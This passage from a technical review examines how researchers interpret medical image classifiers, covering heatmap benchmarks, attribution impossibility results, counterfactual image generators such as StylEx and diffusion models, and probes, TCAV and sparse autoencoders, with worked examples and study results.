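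Heatmaps from newer networks still have lower hit rates than radiologists. On X-rays from the same Stanford collection, Chapagai and colleagues found that Grad-CAM had a hit rate of 0.58 for their convolutional network and 0.38 for their transformer, while radiologists had a hit rate of 0.89.

They also tested whether maps could warn of wrong predictions at new hospitals. For each positive finding by a network, they measured how strongly the map was concentrated on the chest and calculated the chance that a correct finding scored higher than a false one. They did the same for the network's confidence. These are the AUCs for the convolutional network:

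| Hospital data | Concentration of the map | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, where it was trained | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Stanford | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Hanoi | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Adding the map to a confidence-based error detector fitted at the NIH did not help at any hospital, and it made the detector worse in Hanoi. Predictions with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at the NIH but more often right in Hanoi. A faithful map can still be useless for detecting errors, because a network may rely on the heart and misjudge its size. The measure was also crude, since it recorded only whether the attribution fell on the chest.

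For hidden signals, the main problem with these benchmarks is that they measure *localisation*, the ability to find what a radiologist would mark. A good score is weak evidence of faithfulness. Arun and colleagues averaged all the outlines in their training and validation images into one fixed map and used it for every patient. On pneumonia, this map matched the true outlines better than seven of the eight methods, although it contained no information about any network. Only XRAI beat it, and XRAI had failed the weight test.

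A poor score is just as ambiguous, because a map that highlights an area outside the outline may be wrong, or it may faithfully show a cue that the radiologist left out or doesn't know about. For example, much of a chest drain can lie outside the outline of the pneumothorax it treats. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that people may call a map "bad" because it correctly reveals a shortcut.

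If we don't already know which features a model uses, we can't tell an unfaithful heatmap from a faithful heatmap of a model that uses the wrong features. DeGrave and colleagues could tell that their COVID-19 networks used the marker in the corner of the X-ray because moving the marker changed the prediction. A heatmap alone could not have shown this, and a localisation benchmark would have counted it as an error if the heatmap highlighted the marker.

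When a network predicts sex from a retinal image, no ophthalmologist can outline the correct region. This is also a problem for the procedure Lago and colleagues recommend, in which an explanation should pass tests of consistency, plausibility and faithfulness before doctors evaluate it. That order makes sense for a known disease, but when experts cannot see the signal, it could discard the maps that show something new.

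### What attributions cannot reveal

Some failures follow from the mathematics. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers a user who tries to infer from an attribution how the prediction would change if a feature changed. Its theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature receives the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

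A model with one pixel shows the problem. Let the baseline brightness be 0 and the actual brightness 1.

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 0.8 | Score at 1 | Attribution | Effect of slightly more brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Raises the score |
| B | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Lowers the score |
| C | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | Raises the score |

The scores follow straight lines between these points and continue in the same direction just past 1. Models A and B have the same attribution but respond in opposite ways to changes in brightness. Model C has an attribution of zero but is more sensitive to brightness than A. Any complete method must produce these attributions, because the single pixel has to receive the whole difference in score from the baseline.

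The theorem generalises this example. It assumes that the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user cares about, and that the possible models include one that behaves in any chosen way near the image and consists of straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second condition. Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the image and any attribution value, some model has both. In the worst case, a rule for reading the attributions that detects reliance on a feature 80% of the time also raises a false alarm at least 80% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

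The theorem covers all the models a network could represent, but training might produce only the well-behaved ones, so it doesn't show that every such map is misleading. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested trained networks on eight datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect. Integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but every method was close to chance on images.

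The theorem does not rule out plain gradients for very small changes, since a gradient is by definition the effect of such a change. But gradients are not guaranteed to reflect the effect of larger changes, such as removing a blood vessel. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes giving attributions to groups of features instead.

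Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting from a specific question and running the model many times to answer it. For example, to find out whether a network uses a watermark, a user can vary the watermark and record the predictions. This takes more computation than producing a single heatmap and requires the user to have a candidate feature in mind, but the answer is based on the network's actual behaviour.

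### Can an imperfect explanation still be useful?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin raised a more general objection in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019). An explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. Any other explanation must be wrong about some cases. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one patient in ten, and the doctor may not know which ones. Rudin proposes building models that people can understand from the start. A later section discusses the ethical side of this proposal.

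One reply is that an approximation can still predict what a model will do, and researchers can measure how often it is right. Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) take this view in *From Explainable to Explained AI*. They regard a heatmap as a measurement and reserve the word "explanation" for a description in words that predicts the model's output on new images. Such a description is testable because it can turn out to be false.

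Researchers tested explanations of a network that uses microscope images to estimate the risk from colorectal cancer. They gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, a written description of each of 132 image patches and a proposed explanation, and had it predict whether the network's score for each patch was high or low. A short explanation, that tumour cells raise the score and immune cells lower it, gave an AUC of 0.62, or 0.77 on the 29 patches with the most extreme scores. The reversed explanation gave 0.38 and 0.11, and an irrelevant one about cows and camels gave 0.55 and 0.60.

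A more detailed explanation did no better than the short one. The researchers also found errors in it by sliding a window across the tissue and watching the score. The explanation implied that well-organised tissue lowers the risk score, but healthy glands often raised it.

This reply works best for a scientist or developer, who can use a description that is usually right and investigate the exceptions. It is less useful to a doctor with one patient, because an average success rate does not show whether the explanation holds for that patient. Rudin's alternative is also hard to apply to a hidden signal at first, because an understandable model needs features that people can name, and finding those features is the purpose of the investigation.

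### What a careful user can conclude

Suppose a Grad-CAM map for a network that predicts sex highlights the optic disc. Suppose also that the map changes when the network's weights are randomized, and that networks trained from different initial weights give similar maps. Hiding the disc lowers the network's score more than hiding random areas of the same size, regardless of what fills the hidden area. When a mark is added to the images as a test, the maps highlight it only for networks that use it.

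The user may then conclude that the area around the disc influences this network's predictions on images like those tested. The strongest evidence comes from hiding the disc, because that test changes the image itself. The user still doesn't know which property of the area matters or why it is linked with sex. The user also can't assume that the areas the map left dark are irrelevant, since they may contain redundant cues.

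A network may rely on a consistent signal even if its heatmap fails these tests. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports a negative result for heatmaps of networks that recognise AI-generated pictures, and attributes it to the evidence being a texture spread over the picture rather than a compact object. Some hidden signals in medical images may also be textures of this kind, and a user would learn more about them by changing the texture of the whole image than by looking for a better map.

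## Generating altered images to show what changes the prediction

A heatmap doesn't show which property of a region matters. To find out, an investigator can change an image just enough to change the classifier's prediction, then compare this *counterfactual image* with the original. If only the width of the vessels differs, for example, vessel width is a good candidate for what the network uses.

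Given an original image *x*, a classifier *f* and a measure *d* of how much two images differ, the investigator looks for an image *x′* that minimizes *d(x, x′)* while *f(x′)* gives the desired answer.

Searching pixel by pixel for a change that alters the prediction usually gives a useless result. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of the 262,144 pixels in a 512 by 512 image, and every weight is 0.0005 or −0.0005. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.004 is about one grey level out of 256, which nobody would notice. Shifting every pixel by that amount in the direction that raises the score adds 262,144 × 0.0005 × 0.004, or about 0.52. This can flip the prediction even though the two images look identical. Researchers call the altered image an *adversarial example*.

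Most methods avoid this by adding a *generator*, a second network that draws realistic images from a list of numbers. The search changes those numbers instead of the pixels, so each step alters something like the size of the heart.

### How StylEx works

Lang and colleagues, a team based mainly at Google, used a generator called StylEx on eight prediction tasks. They first trained a classifier for each task. Four of the classifiers fell below the team's threshold, an AUC of about 0.8, and two of those were just above 0.70.

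They then trained the generator on the same images. An encoder *E* turns an image *X* into a list of numbers, and the generator *G* draws a copy, *G(E(X))*, from the list. A further network, the discriminator, learns to tell the copies from real images. Training the encoder and generator minimises

L = L_adv + 0.1 × L_rec + 0.1 × L_cls

L_adv is low when the discriminator cannot tell the copies from real images. L_rec measures how much each copy differs from its original, both pixel by pixel and on a scale designed to match human perception. L_cls measures how much the classifier's output differs between the copy and the original. Without L_cls, the generator could produce a convincing retina that lacked the faint detail the classifier relies on. Training took eight days on four of Google's specialised chips.

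The generator has 5,952 numbers, called style coordinates, that control how the image looks. Lang and colleagues discarded the first 2,048, which tended to produce coarse and unrealistic changes. They raised and lowered each of the others by four standard deviations in 1,000 images and recorded how often the classifier's output changed by more than 0.15. They usually kept a coordinate if the output changed by that much in more than about 10% of the images in both classes, or about 20% in one class. They also required that raising and lowering the coordinate move the prediction in opposite directions.

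The researchers adjusted these percentages by hand for each classifier, aiming for about ten attributes, so the number that passed is a poor measure of how many features a classifier uses. An attribute could also pass even if it made little difference to the prediction in almost nine out of ten images.

Finally, a panel of experts reviewed some of the attributes. For chest X-rays, the panel consisted of a radiologist, two machine-learning engineers, two epidemiologists with expertise in social factors, a specialist in how people use computers, and a scientist who had worked across several medical fields. Two ophthalmologists replaced the radiologist for the eye images. The panel watched animations of each attribute increasing and decreasing in five images, with the predictions alongside. The clinicians described the change, the social scientists added their notes, and everyone searched the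 literature before discussing the results together.

| Image | Prediction | AUC | Attributes that passed | Attributes the panel reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside of the eye | Cataract | 0.87 | 4 | 2 |
| Outside of the eye | Low haemoglobin | 0.79 | 5 | 2 |
| Outside of the eye | High HbA1c (9% or more) | 0.70 | 3 | 2 |
| Retina | Sex | 0.94 | 6 | 1 |
| Retina | High systolic blood pressure | 0.78 | 4 | 1 |
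| Retina | Smoking | 0.71 | 3 | 1 |
| Chest X-ray | Any abnormality | 0.97 | 8 | 3 |
| Chest X-ray | Black race | 0.96 | 9 | 3 |

### Known signs, confounders and possible discoveries

Cataract was a *positive control*, a task where doctors already know what the classifier should find. Cataract clouds the lens of the eye, and the altered images showed two familiar signs of this. Pale spokes grew from the edge of the lens towards its centre, and the red glow of light reflected from the retina dimmed. For abnormal chest X-rays, the left side of the heart grew larger and the space between the lungs widened. Radiologists associate both changes with disease.

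StylEx also recovered known signs that do not define the condition. Narrower arteries in the retina raised the score for high blood pressure, wider veins raised the score for smoking, and fainter vessels on the white of the eye raised the score for low haemoglobin. The method can therefore find real signs, but it may miss others, and an unfamiliar attribute may be less trustworthy than these.

Thicker, darker eyeliner also raised the score for low haemoglobin. Lang and colleagues had trained the same classifier to predict sex and age, which let them check whether an attribute was linked to either of these likely confounders. Adding eyeliner also raised the score for female sex, which supports the explanation that make-up was a proxy for sex. The panel said developers would need to address this before anyone considered using such a model.

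A chest X-ray's exposure affected its abnormality score, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. Its abstract refers to underexposure, while its results and the panel's notes describe darker, overexposed images. The panel suspected that the effect came from portable X-rays, whose exposure varies more. This explanation could fit either direction, so it is hard to test without examining portable and standard X-rays separately.

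In the race classifier, more conspicuous bones raised the score for Black patients. Gichoya and colleagues had found that networks could predict race without the brightest pixels, so bone may be a cue that this classifier used but not one that every network needs. The panel noted that differences in bone density can come from nutrition or environment, and declined to treat the attribute as biological. A larger upper lung lowered the score, which the panel thought was probably due to confounding.

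The score for Black race was also higher when the collarbones were lower relative to the top of the lungs. Collarbones tend to appear higher in front-to-back X-rays, the view used for patients in bed. In this dataset, 68.9% of Black patients' images had that view, compared with 75.9% of White patients' images, so the direction of the effect fits the data. It also agrees with Lotter's evidence that the view helps networks to predict race. The direction surprised the panel, which had expected the view to be more common among Black patients because of their higher hospitalisation rates.

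Some attributes might be new to medicine. A paler eyelid margin raised the score for high HbA1c, possibly because diabetes is associated with disease of the oil glands there. Clearer visibility of the vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina, raised the score for male sex, although earlier research had suggested the opposite. The panel suspected that the men and women in UK Biobank differed in short-sightedness or eye pigmentation, either of which could affect how clearly the choroid shows.

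Another attribute probably reflected how patients entered the dataset, although it looked like a discovery. A thicker corneal arcus, a pale ring around the iris that becomes more common with age, lowered the score for high HbA1c. Since HbA1c also tends to rise with age, one would expect a thicker arcus to raise the score. But the photographs came from a screening programme that referred patients elsewhere once they had serious diabetic eye disease, so the older patients who remained were relatively healthy. The researchers' plots of HbA1c and eye disease against age supported this explanation.

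### Animations from a simpler generator

StylEx needs a new generator for each classifier. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, proposed a cheaper method that works with classifiers that already exist. They trained one *autoencoder*, an encoder *E* followed by a decoder *D* that rebuilds the image, on four collections of chest X-rays. For an image with the code *z = E(x)*, they calculate

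z_λ = z + λ × ∂f(D(z))/∂z

and draw *D(z_λ)*. The gradient gives the direction in which the code must move to raise the classifier's score, and λ sets how far it moves. A series of values gives the frames of a short animation, in which the heart might shrink as the score for an enlarged heart falls.

Latent shift can use the same autoencoder with many classifiers, so users can compare them. In one X-ray, a classifier for enlarged hearts responded mainly to one side of the heart, while another responded to both. Unlike StylEx, latent shift moves all the features together along one direction and does not separate them into attributes.

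Two radiologists viewed 240 predictions, half of them wrong, with these animations and with ordinary heatmaps. Compared with the heatmaps, the animations raised their confidence on a five-point scale by 0.15 when the model was right and by 0.04 when it was wrong, which was not statistically significant. The gain was small, but the radiologists' comments were informative. One thought the model was using a chest tube to detect pneumothorax.

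### Diffusion models

Newer methods mostly use *diffusion models*, which learn to remove noise from images. To make a counterfactual, a researcher adds noise to the patient's image and then removes the noise in small steps. At each step, the classifier's gradient pushes the image towards the desired prediction.

Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, applied this to diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. Their method added small haemorrhages to images of healthy retinas and removed them from images of diseased ones, largely preserving the vessels and optic disc. Ten ophthalmologists and AI researchers picked out the generated image from sets of three 36.3% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The ophthalmologists picked out images from an older method, which used no generator, 90.4% of the time.

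Five ophthalmologists then graded 20 real and 20 generated images for disease, and were right about 81% of the real ones and 78% of the generated ones. The researchers chose generated images that most people in the previous test had mistaken for real ones, so a typical generated image may be less convincing. Each generated image took a little over a minute to produce.

*MedDiME* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) runs the diffusion on a compressed version of the image. On photographs of skin, it changed the classifier's answer between melanoma and harmless mole in 96.6% of cases, compared with 91.8% for DiME, a diffusion method from 2022, and was more than 40 times faster. But its classifier also works on the compressed values, so the altered images explain that classifier and not one trained on ordinary pixels.

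A generated image can look realistic without faithfully explaining a classifier's prediction. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), a radiologist with more than 35 years' experience rated 70 generated and 30 real mammograms without knowing which were which. These ratings tested only the generator. The researchers chose not to analyse how predictions changed between originals and counterfactuals, because they thought this would reveal little about what the classifier had learned.

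### Counterfactuals without a generator

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that using a generator to explain a classifier means explaining one black box with another. A lesion might appear in the altered image because the classifier's prediction depends on it or because the generator usually draws one.

Their alternative uses pixel values from real images. For each image that the classifier classifies as diseased, they find a minimal set of pixels that is enough for that classification and whose removal changes it. To alter an image classified as healthy, they find the most similar diseased one. They then shift the pixels in a small rectangle of the healthy image towards the values in the diseased image's set, and enlarge the rectangle if the classification does not change.

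The evaluation used 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin, and counted a counterfactual as successful only if it stayed close to the original. The method succeeded for 85% of the brain scans within a perceptual distance of 0.25, where 0 means identical, and for 67% of the skin images within 0.48. The diffusion method used for comparison also changed the classifier's predictions, but its brain images were much further from the originals. On skin images, the generators succeeded more often than the new method once larger changes were allowed.

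A *GAN*, the type of generator that StylEx is based on, made nearly the same image for every patient. It had apparently learned a single edit that produced the desired prediction. A user who saw only one of these images could have mistaken it for an explanation of that patient's scan.

Kelly and colleagues argue that someone auditing a classifier needs the closest image that changes its prediction, even if no real patient could look like that. This is reasonable for finding weaknesses, but using such an image to explain a hidden signal has the same problem as the deletion tests, because an odd-looking patch may change the prediction just by being unlike the training images.

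### When the generator cannot draw the signal

Altered images can reveal a feature the model relies on only if the generator can draw that feature. Cohen and colleagues found that an autoencoder with too short a code lost small structures such as the ribs, and one with too long a code produced spotty changes that did not clearly alter the disease. Zeng and colleagues tested removing pacemakers from chest X-rays but not adding them, because diffusion models tend to draw such intricate objects poorly.

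The generator may also fail to produce combinations of features that are rare in its training data. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a face generator that tended not to add beards to women's faces. A user who saw no beards in the altered images might wrongly conclude that the classifier ignored them.

An investigator can check for this by running the classifier on the generator's unaltered copies of the images. If the classifier's AUC is 0.97 on the originals and 0.70 on the copies, the copies have lost much of the signal, and the counterfactuals cannot be expected to show it. A high AUC on the copies is less conclusive for StylEx, because its generator also receives the classifier's output for the original image. The generator could therefore draw a typical sign of the predicted class even if the encoder had missed that sign in the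 patient's image. Planting a known cue in the training images, as researchers do to test heatmaps, is a stricter check because the investigator knows what the generator should draw.

### When several features change together

A generator learns which features occur together, so editing one may also change another. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) reports that a standard diffusion method shifted patients' apparent race and sex when researchers meant to change only a finding on their chest X-rays. In *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging* (2025), changing a patient's age also changed the fluid around the lungs. If the classifier's score changes after such an edit, either feature could be responsible.

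Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, check for this by giving the counterfactual to other classifiers. They divide the change in another classifier's output by the change in the explained classifier's output. If the explained classifier's output falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and an age classifier's output falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the *relative change* is −0.3/−0.6 = 0.5. A value near 0 means the edit barely changed apparent age.

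They tested the measure on photographs of faces by adding 0.3 times the output of an eyebrow classifier to that of a smile classifier. In their example, the relative change for arched eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97. The autoencoder was the same both times, so the difference must have come from the classifier. With only one classifier, a high value could equally mean that the autoencoder cannot change a smile without changing the eyebrows.

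The check also requires a classifier for every feature that might have changed, and nobody has one for a feature that experts have not yet recognised. A better generator can reduce the unwanted changes themselves, as the *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* method does. Müller, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling representations of retinal images with generative models*, trained a retinal generator to keep patient features separate from camera effects. With such a generator, an investigator could vary the camera effects alone and see whether the prediction of sex changed.

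### When the change is invisible

Even with a generator, a counterfactual can resemble an adversarial example, changing the prediction through barely visible changes to the image. When Ilanchezian and colleagues guided their diffusion model with an ordinary classifier, the lesions it added to healthy retinas were hardly noticeable. The lesions were visible when they used a *robust* classifier, which is trained to give stable answers despite tiny adversarial changes to an image.

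The robust classifier had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on healthy and diseased eyes) of 74.4%, compared with 80.7% for the ordinary one. The researchers therefore combined the gradients of the two. This gave clearer pictures, but the lesions in them may partly reflect what the robust classifier had learned, so they are weaker evidence of what the ordinary classifier relies on.

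An investigator can test a suspicious counterfactual by blurring it slightly or adding a little noise. If the prediction returns to its original value while the visible change remains, the visible change probably did not cause the shift. The investigator can also make the same change by other means, for example by painting eyeliner onto unaltered photographs to see whether the score for low haemoglobin rises.

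These tests are harder to interpret when experts cannot see the signal, because it may itself be faint. Slight blurring could remove a real difference in texture as easily as an adversarial pattern. Testing the altered image on separately trained networks gives some further evidence, although adversarial changes sometimes fool several networks. The strongest test is to look for the same difference between groups of real photographs, where no generator could have introduced it.

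### When experts name what looks familiar

Someone still has to put the change into words, and an expert is likely to notice and name features familiar from medical training. Because time was limited, the panel reviewed only 15 of the 42 attributes that passed Lang and colleagues' filter. One expert in each field had chosen the 15, partly because they were easy to see and physiologically plausible, which favoured familiar signs over strange ones. For the prediction of sex, the panel discussed one of six attributes. The experts could not describe or explain some of the changes.

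Experts can also find a good explanation for a result that did not occur. Before the medical experts knew whether a thicker corneal arcus raised or lowered the score, they reasoned that a thicker ring meant an older patient and probably worse control of diabetes. The effect was the opposite, and they had to find another explanation.

That episode suggests having several experts independently write down what changed, and which way they expect it to move the score, before they learn the task or see the prediction. Some of the animations should show decoy attributes that do not affect the classifier. If the experts explain the decoys just as readily, their explanations of the real attributes deserve little weight.

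When researchers know what a model relies on, they can directly measure whether people interpret it correctly. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked 240 people to identify which attributes of artificial images a model relied on. Overall, counterfactuals helped about as much as looking at ordinary examples next to the model's predictions, although people identified some attributes more accurately with counterfactuals. Investigators should therefore also compare real images that the model scores high with ones it scores low, which takes very little effort and needs no generator.

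### What moves the model and what causes the disease

If an attribute passes all these checks, the investigator has good evidence that changing it changes the classifier's output. This is a causal claim about the classifier, not about the patient. Lang and colleagues say that their method was not designed to assess causality.

The results include several different relationships between a feature and a condition. The spokes in the lens are part of the cataract itself. Narrowed arteries in the retina can be a result of high blood pressure. Eyeliner neither causes low haemoglobin nor results from it, and washing it off would lower the classifier's score without changing the patient's blood. In all three cases, the animation shows a feature increasing as a score rises.

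Predicting how a patient's X-ray would look if the patient were older requires assumptions about what causes what. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) assumes, among other things, that age causes fluid around the lungs. When its method makes a patient older, the fluid may change too, which is correct under that assumption. The same change would be a flaw in a test of whether a classifier uses age, because the fluid might have changed the score.

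The assumptions come from medical knowledge, and the classifier cannot confirm them. It also cannot show whether the choroidal vessels are more visible in men. That requires measuring how visible the vessels are in real photographs of men and women, while accounting for short-sightedness and pigmentation.

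## Examining features inside the model

A counterfactual image shows only features that a generator can draw. Investigators can avoid this limit by examining the network's internal values, since anything in the picture that affects the prediction has to pass through them, but these values have no labels.

### From an image to a list of numbers

Each channel in a convolutional network is a grid of values for one pattern. An investigator can keep a separate list of channel values for each position, or average each channel over its grid to get one list for the whole image. Averaging makes the values easier to analyse but discards where each pattern appeared. *Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) examined a mammogram network whose last convolutional layer has 2,048 channels, so each position has a list of 2,048 numbers. A vision transformer produces a similar list for each patch of the image.

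Below, *h* is the list from one layer and *f* is the network's score.

### Probes

A linear probe predicts an attribute from the frozen network's values *h* as *w · h + b*. Investigators fit *w* and *b* on one group of patients and test the probe on another, keeping all of a patient's images in the same group.

In *Using a Cross-Task Grid of Linear Probes to Interpret CNN Model Predictions*, Blumer, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) used 140,000 retinal photographs from 68,000 people in UK Biobank. They trained 93 networks of the same design, each to predict a different variable, such as age, sex, a blood test result, or whether the photograph showed a left or right eye. They then fitted probes for all 93 variables at 19 layers of every network, about 164,000 probes in total.

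The probes usually worked best in the middle layers. In general, their performance depended more on the variable they were predicting than on the network's original task. Age was easy to recover whatever that task was, even from a network trained to tell left eyes from right ones, which has no obvious need for it. A successful age probe therefore shows that the network encodes age, but the network may never use it.

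Controls help investigators interpret a probe's results. Blumer and colleagues trained one network on random numbers instead of real labels. If a probe does equally well on such a network, the attribute is easy to read from retinal photographs in general, and investigators learn little about the task from finding it. An untrained network can serve the same purpose. Investigators can also shuffle the attribute among patients and refit the probe, which should then do no better than chance on the test group.

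Another control is to predict the attribute from the network's own target variable instead of its internal values. Age alone predicted systolic blood pressure about as well as probes on the age network did, so those probes may have been detecting age. Probes recovered height better from networks trained on sex or blood testosterone than from the network trained on height itself, and they never explained more than 30% of the variation in height. Men are taller on average, so a height probe may partly be detecting sex.

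To test whether a prediction depends on encoded information, an investigator has to remove it. *Concept erasure* does this by finding a direction *d* of length 1, such as the one from the average *h* of younger patients to that of older patients, and subtracting it:

h′ = h − (h · d) d

In *Shortcut or Overlap*, Sharma (2026) built glaucoma classifiers on the frozen values of three foundation models, using 420 eyes from 210 people. Sharma erased the directions for age and sex, retrained each classifier and measured the loss of AUC.

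| Foundation model | Variation in age that a probe explained | Change in glaucoma AUC after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| RETFound | 65% | −0.057 |
| Dual-IFM | 48% | −0.032 |
| DINOv2 | 34% | −0.090 |

DINOv2 encoded age least strongly, yet its classifier lost the most performance. The confidence intervals overlap, so the order is uncertain, but there is no sign that classifiers rely more on age when it is encoded more strongly. The healthy people in this dataset were younger than the patients with glaucoma. When Sharma compared 79 pairs of diseased and healthy eyes matched on age, the loss was no longer detectable. The classifiers seem to have used age because it helped predict the diagnosis in this dataset.

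In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) erased information about sex, race and age from the internal values of chest X-ray models. Differences in underdiagnosis between age groups then shrank, which suggests that the classifiers had been using some of the erased information.

A probe's failure is also only weak evidence that the information is absent. On a second retinal dataset, Sharma's linear probes could no longer predict age after erasure, but a small neural network could still predict whether patients were 60 or older with an AUC of about 0.72, almost the same as before erasure.

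### Concept directions

A probe's weights define a direction in the space of internal values. *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors* (TCAV), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2017, measures whether moving in such a direction would change the prediction. For a network that predicts sex, a user who suspects vessel width would proceed as follows:

1. Collect photographs with wide vessels and a set of random photographs, and record *h* for each.
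2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. Its weights, scaled to length 1, are the concept direction *v*, which points towards wide vessels.
3. For each photograph *x* of a man, calculate S(x) = v · ∂f/∂h, the rate at which the "male" score rises as *h* moves towards wide vessels.
4. Calculate the TCAV score, the share of these photographs for which S(x) is above zero.

Suppose *h* has only two values, *v* is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient for one photograph is (2, −1). Then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, which is positive. If S is positive for 80 of 100 photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8.

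With thousands of internal values and a few dozen examples, a linear classifier can separate almost any two sets of pictures, so even a meaningless concept has a direction. The significance test therefore repeats the calculation many times, with new random photographs each time. If the *n* scores have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the user calculates

t = (m − 0.5) / (s/√n)

and rejects the concept unless *m* differs significantly from 0.5. Users often also compare the scores with those for directions that separate one random set from another. The size of the score still matters, because the user chooses *n*. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.1, a mean of only 0.52 gives *t* = 4.5, which is highly significant.

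TCAV can detect when a probe misleads. In the earlier example, where the disease score is *x* + *y*, a probe could recover race from *x* − *y*. The gradient of the disease score is (1, 1), and its dot product with the direction (1, −1) is zero. Small errors in the estimated direction would make S positive in some runs and negative in others, so the TCAV scores would average about 0.5 and the concept would fail the test.

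A significant result is evidence that the output is sensitive to that direction, but the direction may represent more than the concept. If most of the photographs with wide vessels come from young people, *v* will partly point towards youth. S(x) also describes only the effect of very small changes, and the score ignores how large that effect is.

The main obstacle to using TCAV on a hidden signal is that the user needs example pictures of the concept, and nobody can collect examples of a feature that nobody has recognised. The user can test vessel width, disc size and everything else on an ophthalmologist's list, and still miss the feature behind the prediction.

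### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* looks for features without a list of concepts. A single channel often responds to several unrelated patterns, so the autoencoder rewrites *h* using a much larger set of units, of which only a few may be active at once. An encoder calculates the activations *z*, and a decoder tries to rebuild *h* from them:

z = max(0, W h + b)

ĥ = V z + c

Training adjusts *W*, *V*, *b* and *c* to minimise

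L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt values, and the second penalises activity in the units. A larger λ leaves fewer units active but makes the rebuilt values less accurate. Nakka used this loss to turn 2,048 values into 16,384 units, and *SCALE* (2026) used it to turn 1,536 values from microscope images of tissue into 12,288. Other versions drop the second term and keep only the largest activations.

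To label a unit, investigators find the images that activate it most and look for what they have in common. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) automated this for 909,873 CT and MRI images in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*. They gave an AI model, MedGemma, five varied images from a unit's top 20, along with details such as the type of scan, and had it write a description. In a separate run, they gave MedGemma the same images and had it pick that description from five candidates. They tested the 100 most coherent units from each of two foundation models, and MedGemma chose correctly for 83 units from one and 70 from the other, where guessing would give 20. The test did not check whether the descriptions held for new images.

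Wesp and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a network with random weights. The best one reproduced 91.5% of the variation in the network's internal values, within the range for the trained version, but the units were far less useful for recognising anatomy. Accurate reproduction is therefore not evidence that the units are meaningful. Ten units kept 87.8% of the trained network's AUC of 0.907, giving an AUC of about 0.80. This is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing would have kept 55%.

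Some studies have found patterns inside a model without showing whether its diagnoses depend on them. In *CXR-LanIC*, Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained 100 related models on chest X-rays and selected about 5,000 patterns from 1.5 million units. They had not yet named the patterns or tested the effect of switching one off. The input also included radiologists' written reports, so a pattern could reflect the text as well as the image. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) found that units from chest X-rays were easier to interpret than the model's original internal values.

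Nakka switched units off in a network, using about 20,000 mammograms. Keeping only the ten units with the highest average activation for each class nearly preserved the AUC in several cases, while setting more than ten to zero made it fall sharply. But removing the most active units also removes much of the network's signal, so general disruption could explain part of the drop. One highly active unit responded to the background of the mammogram. Nakka took this as evidence that the network partly relies on irrelevant areas, but the experiment switched units off in groups and did not test that unit alone.

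In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) used pathologists' outlines to link 69 of 2,048 units to six known tissue structures, then trained a grading network on all 2,048. Gleason patterns 3 to 5 describe how the glands are arranged in prostate cancer. For each pattern, the researchers switched off its named units and counted how many small areas the network still assigned to it. They added the missing control by also switching off 20 random sets of unnamed units that were active equally often.

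| Pattern | Named units switched off | Change in areas assigned to the pattern | Range for the random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

This is good evidence that the network uses the named units, although units that are active equally often may not be equally strong. About half of the pattern 4 areas remained, so unnamed units must also have carried evidence for that pattern. The grading network was trained directly on the sparse units, an advantage that most investigations lack.

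Even a well-labelled unit can mix features. In one retinal model, Sharma found that 7 of the 20 units that best predicted glaucoma were also among the 20 that best predicted age. An ophthalmologist judged 13 of 19 units clinically meaningful. One of the rejected units predicted short-sightedness well but responded to the border of the photograph. Training an autoencoder again from a different random start can also produce different units.

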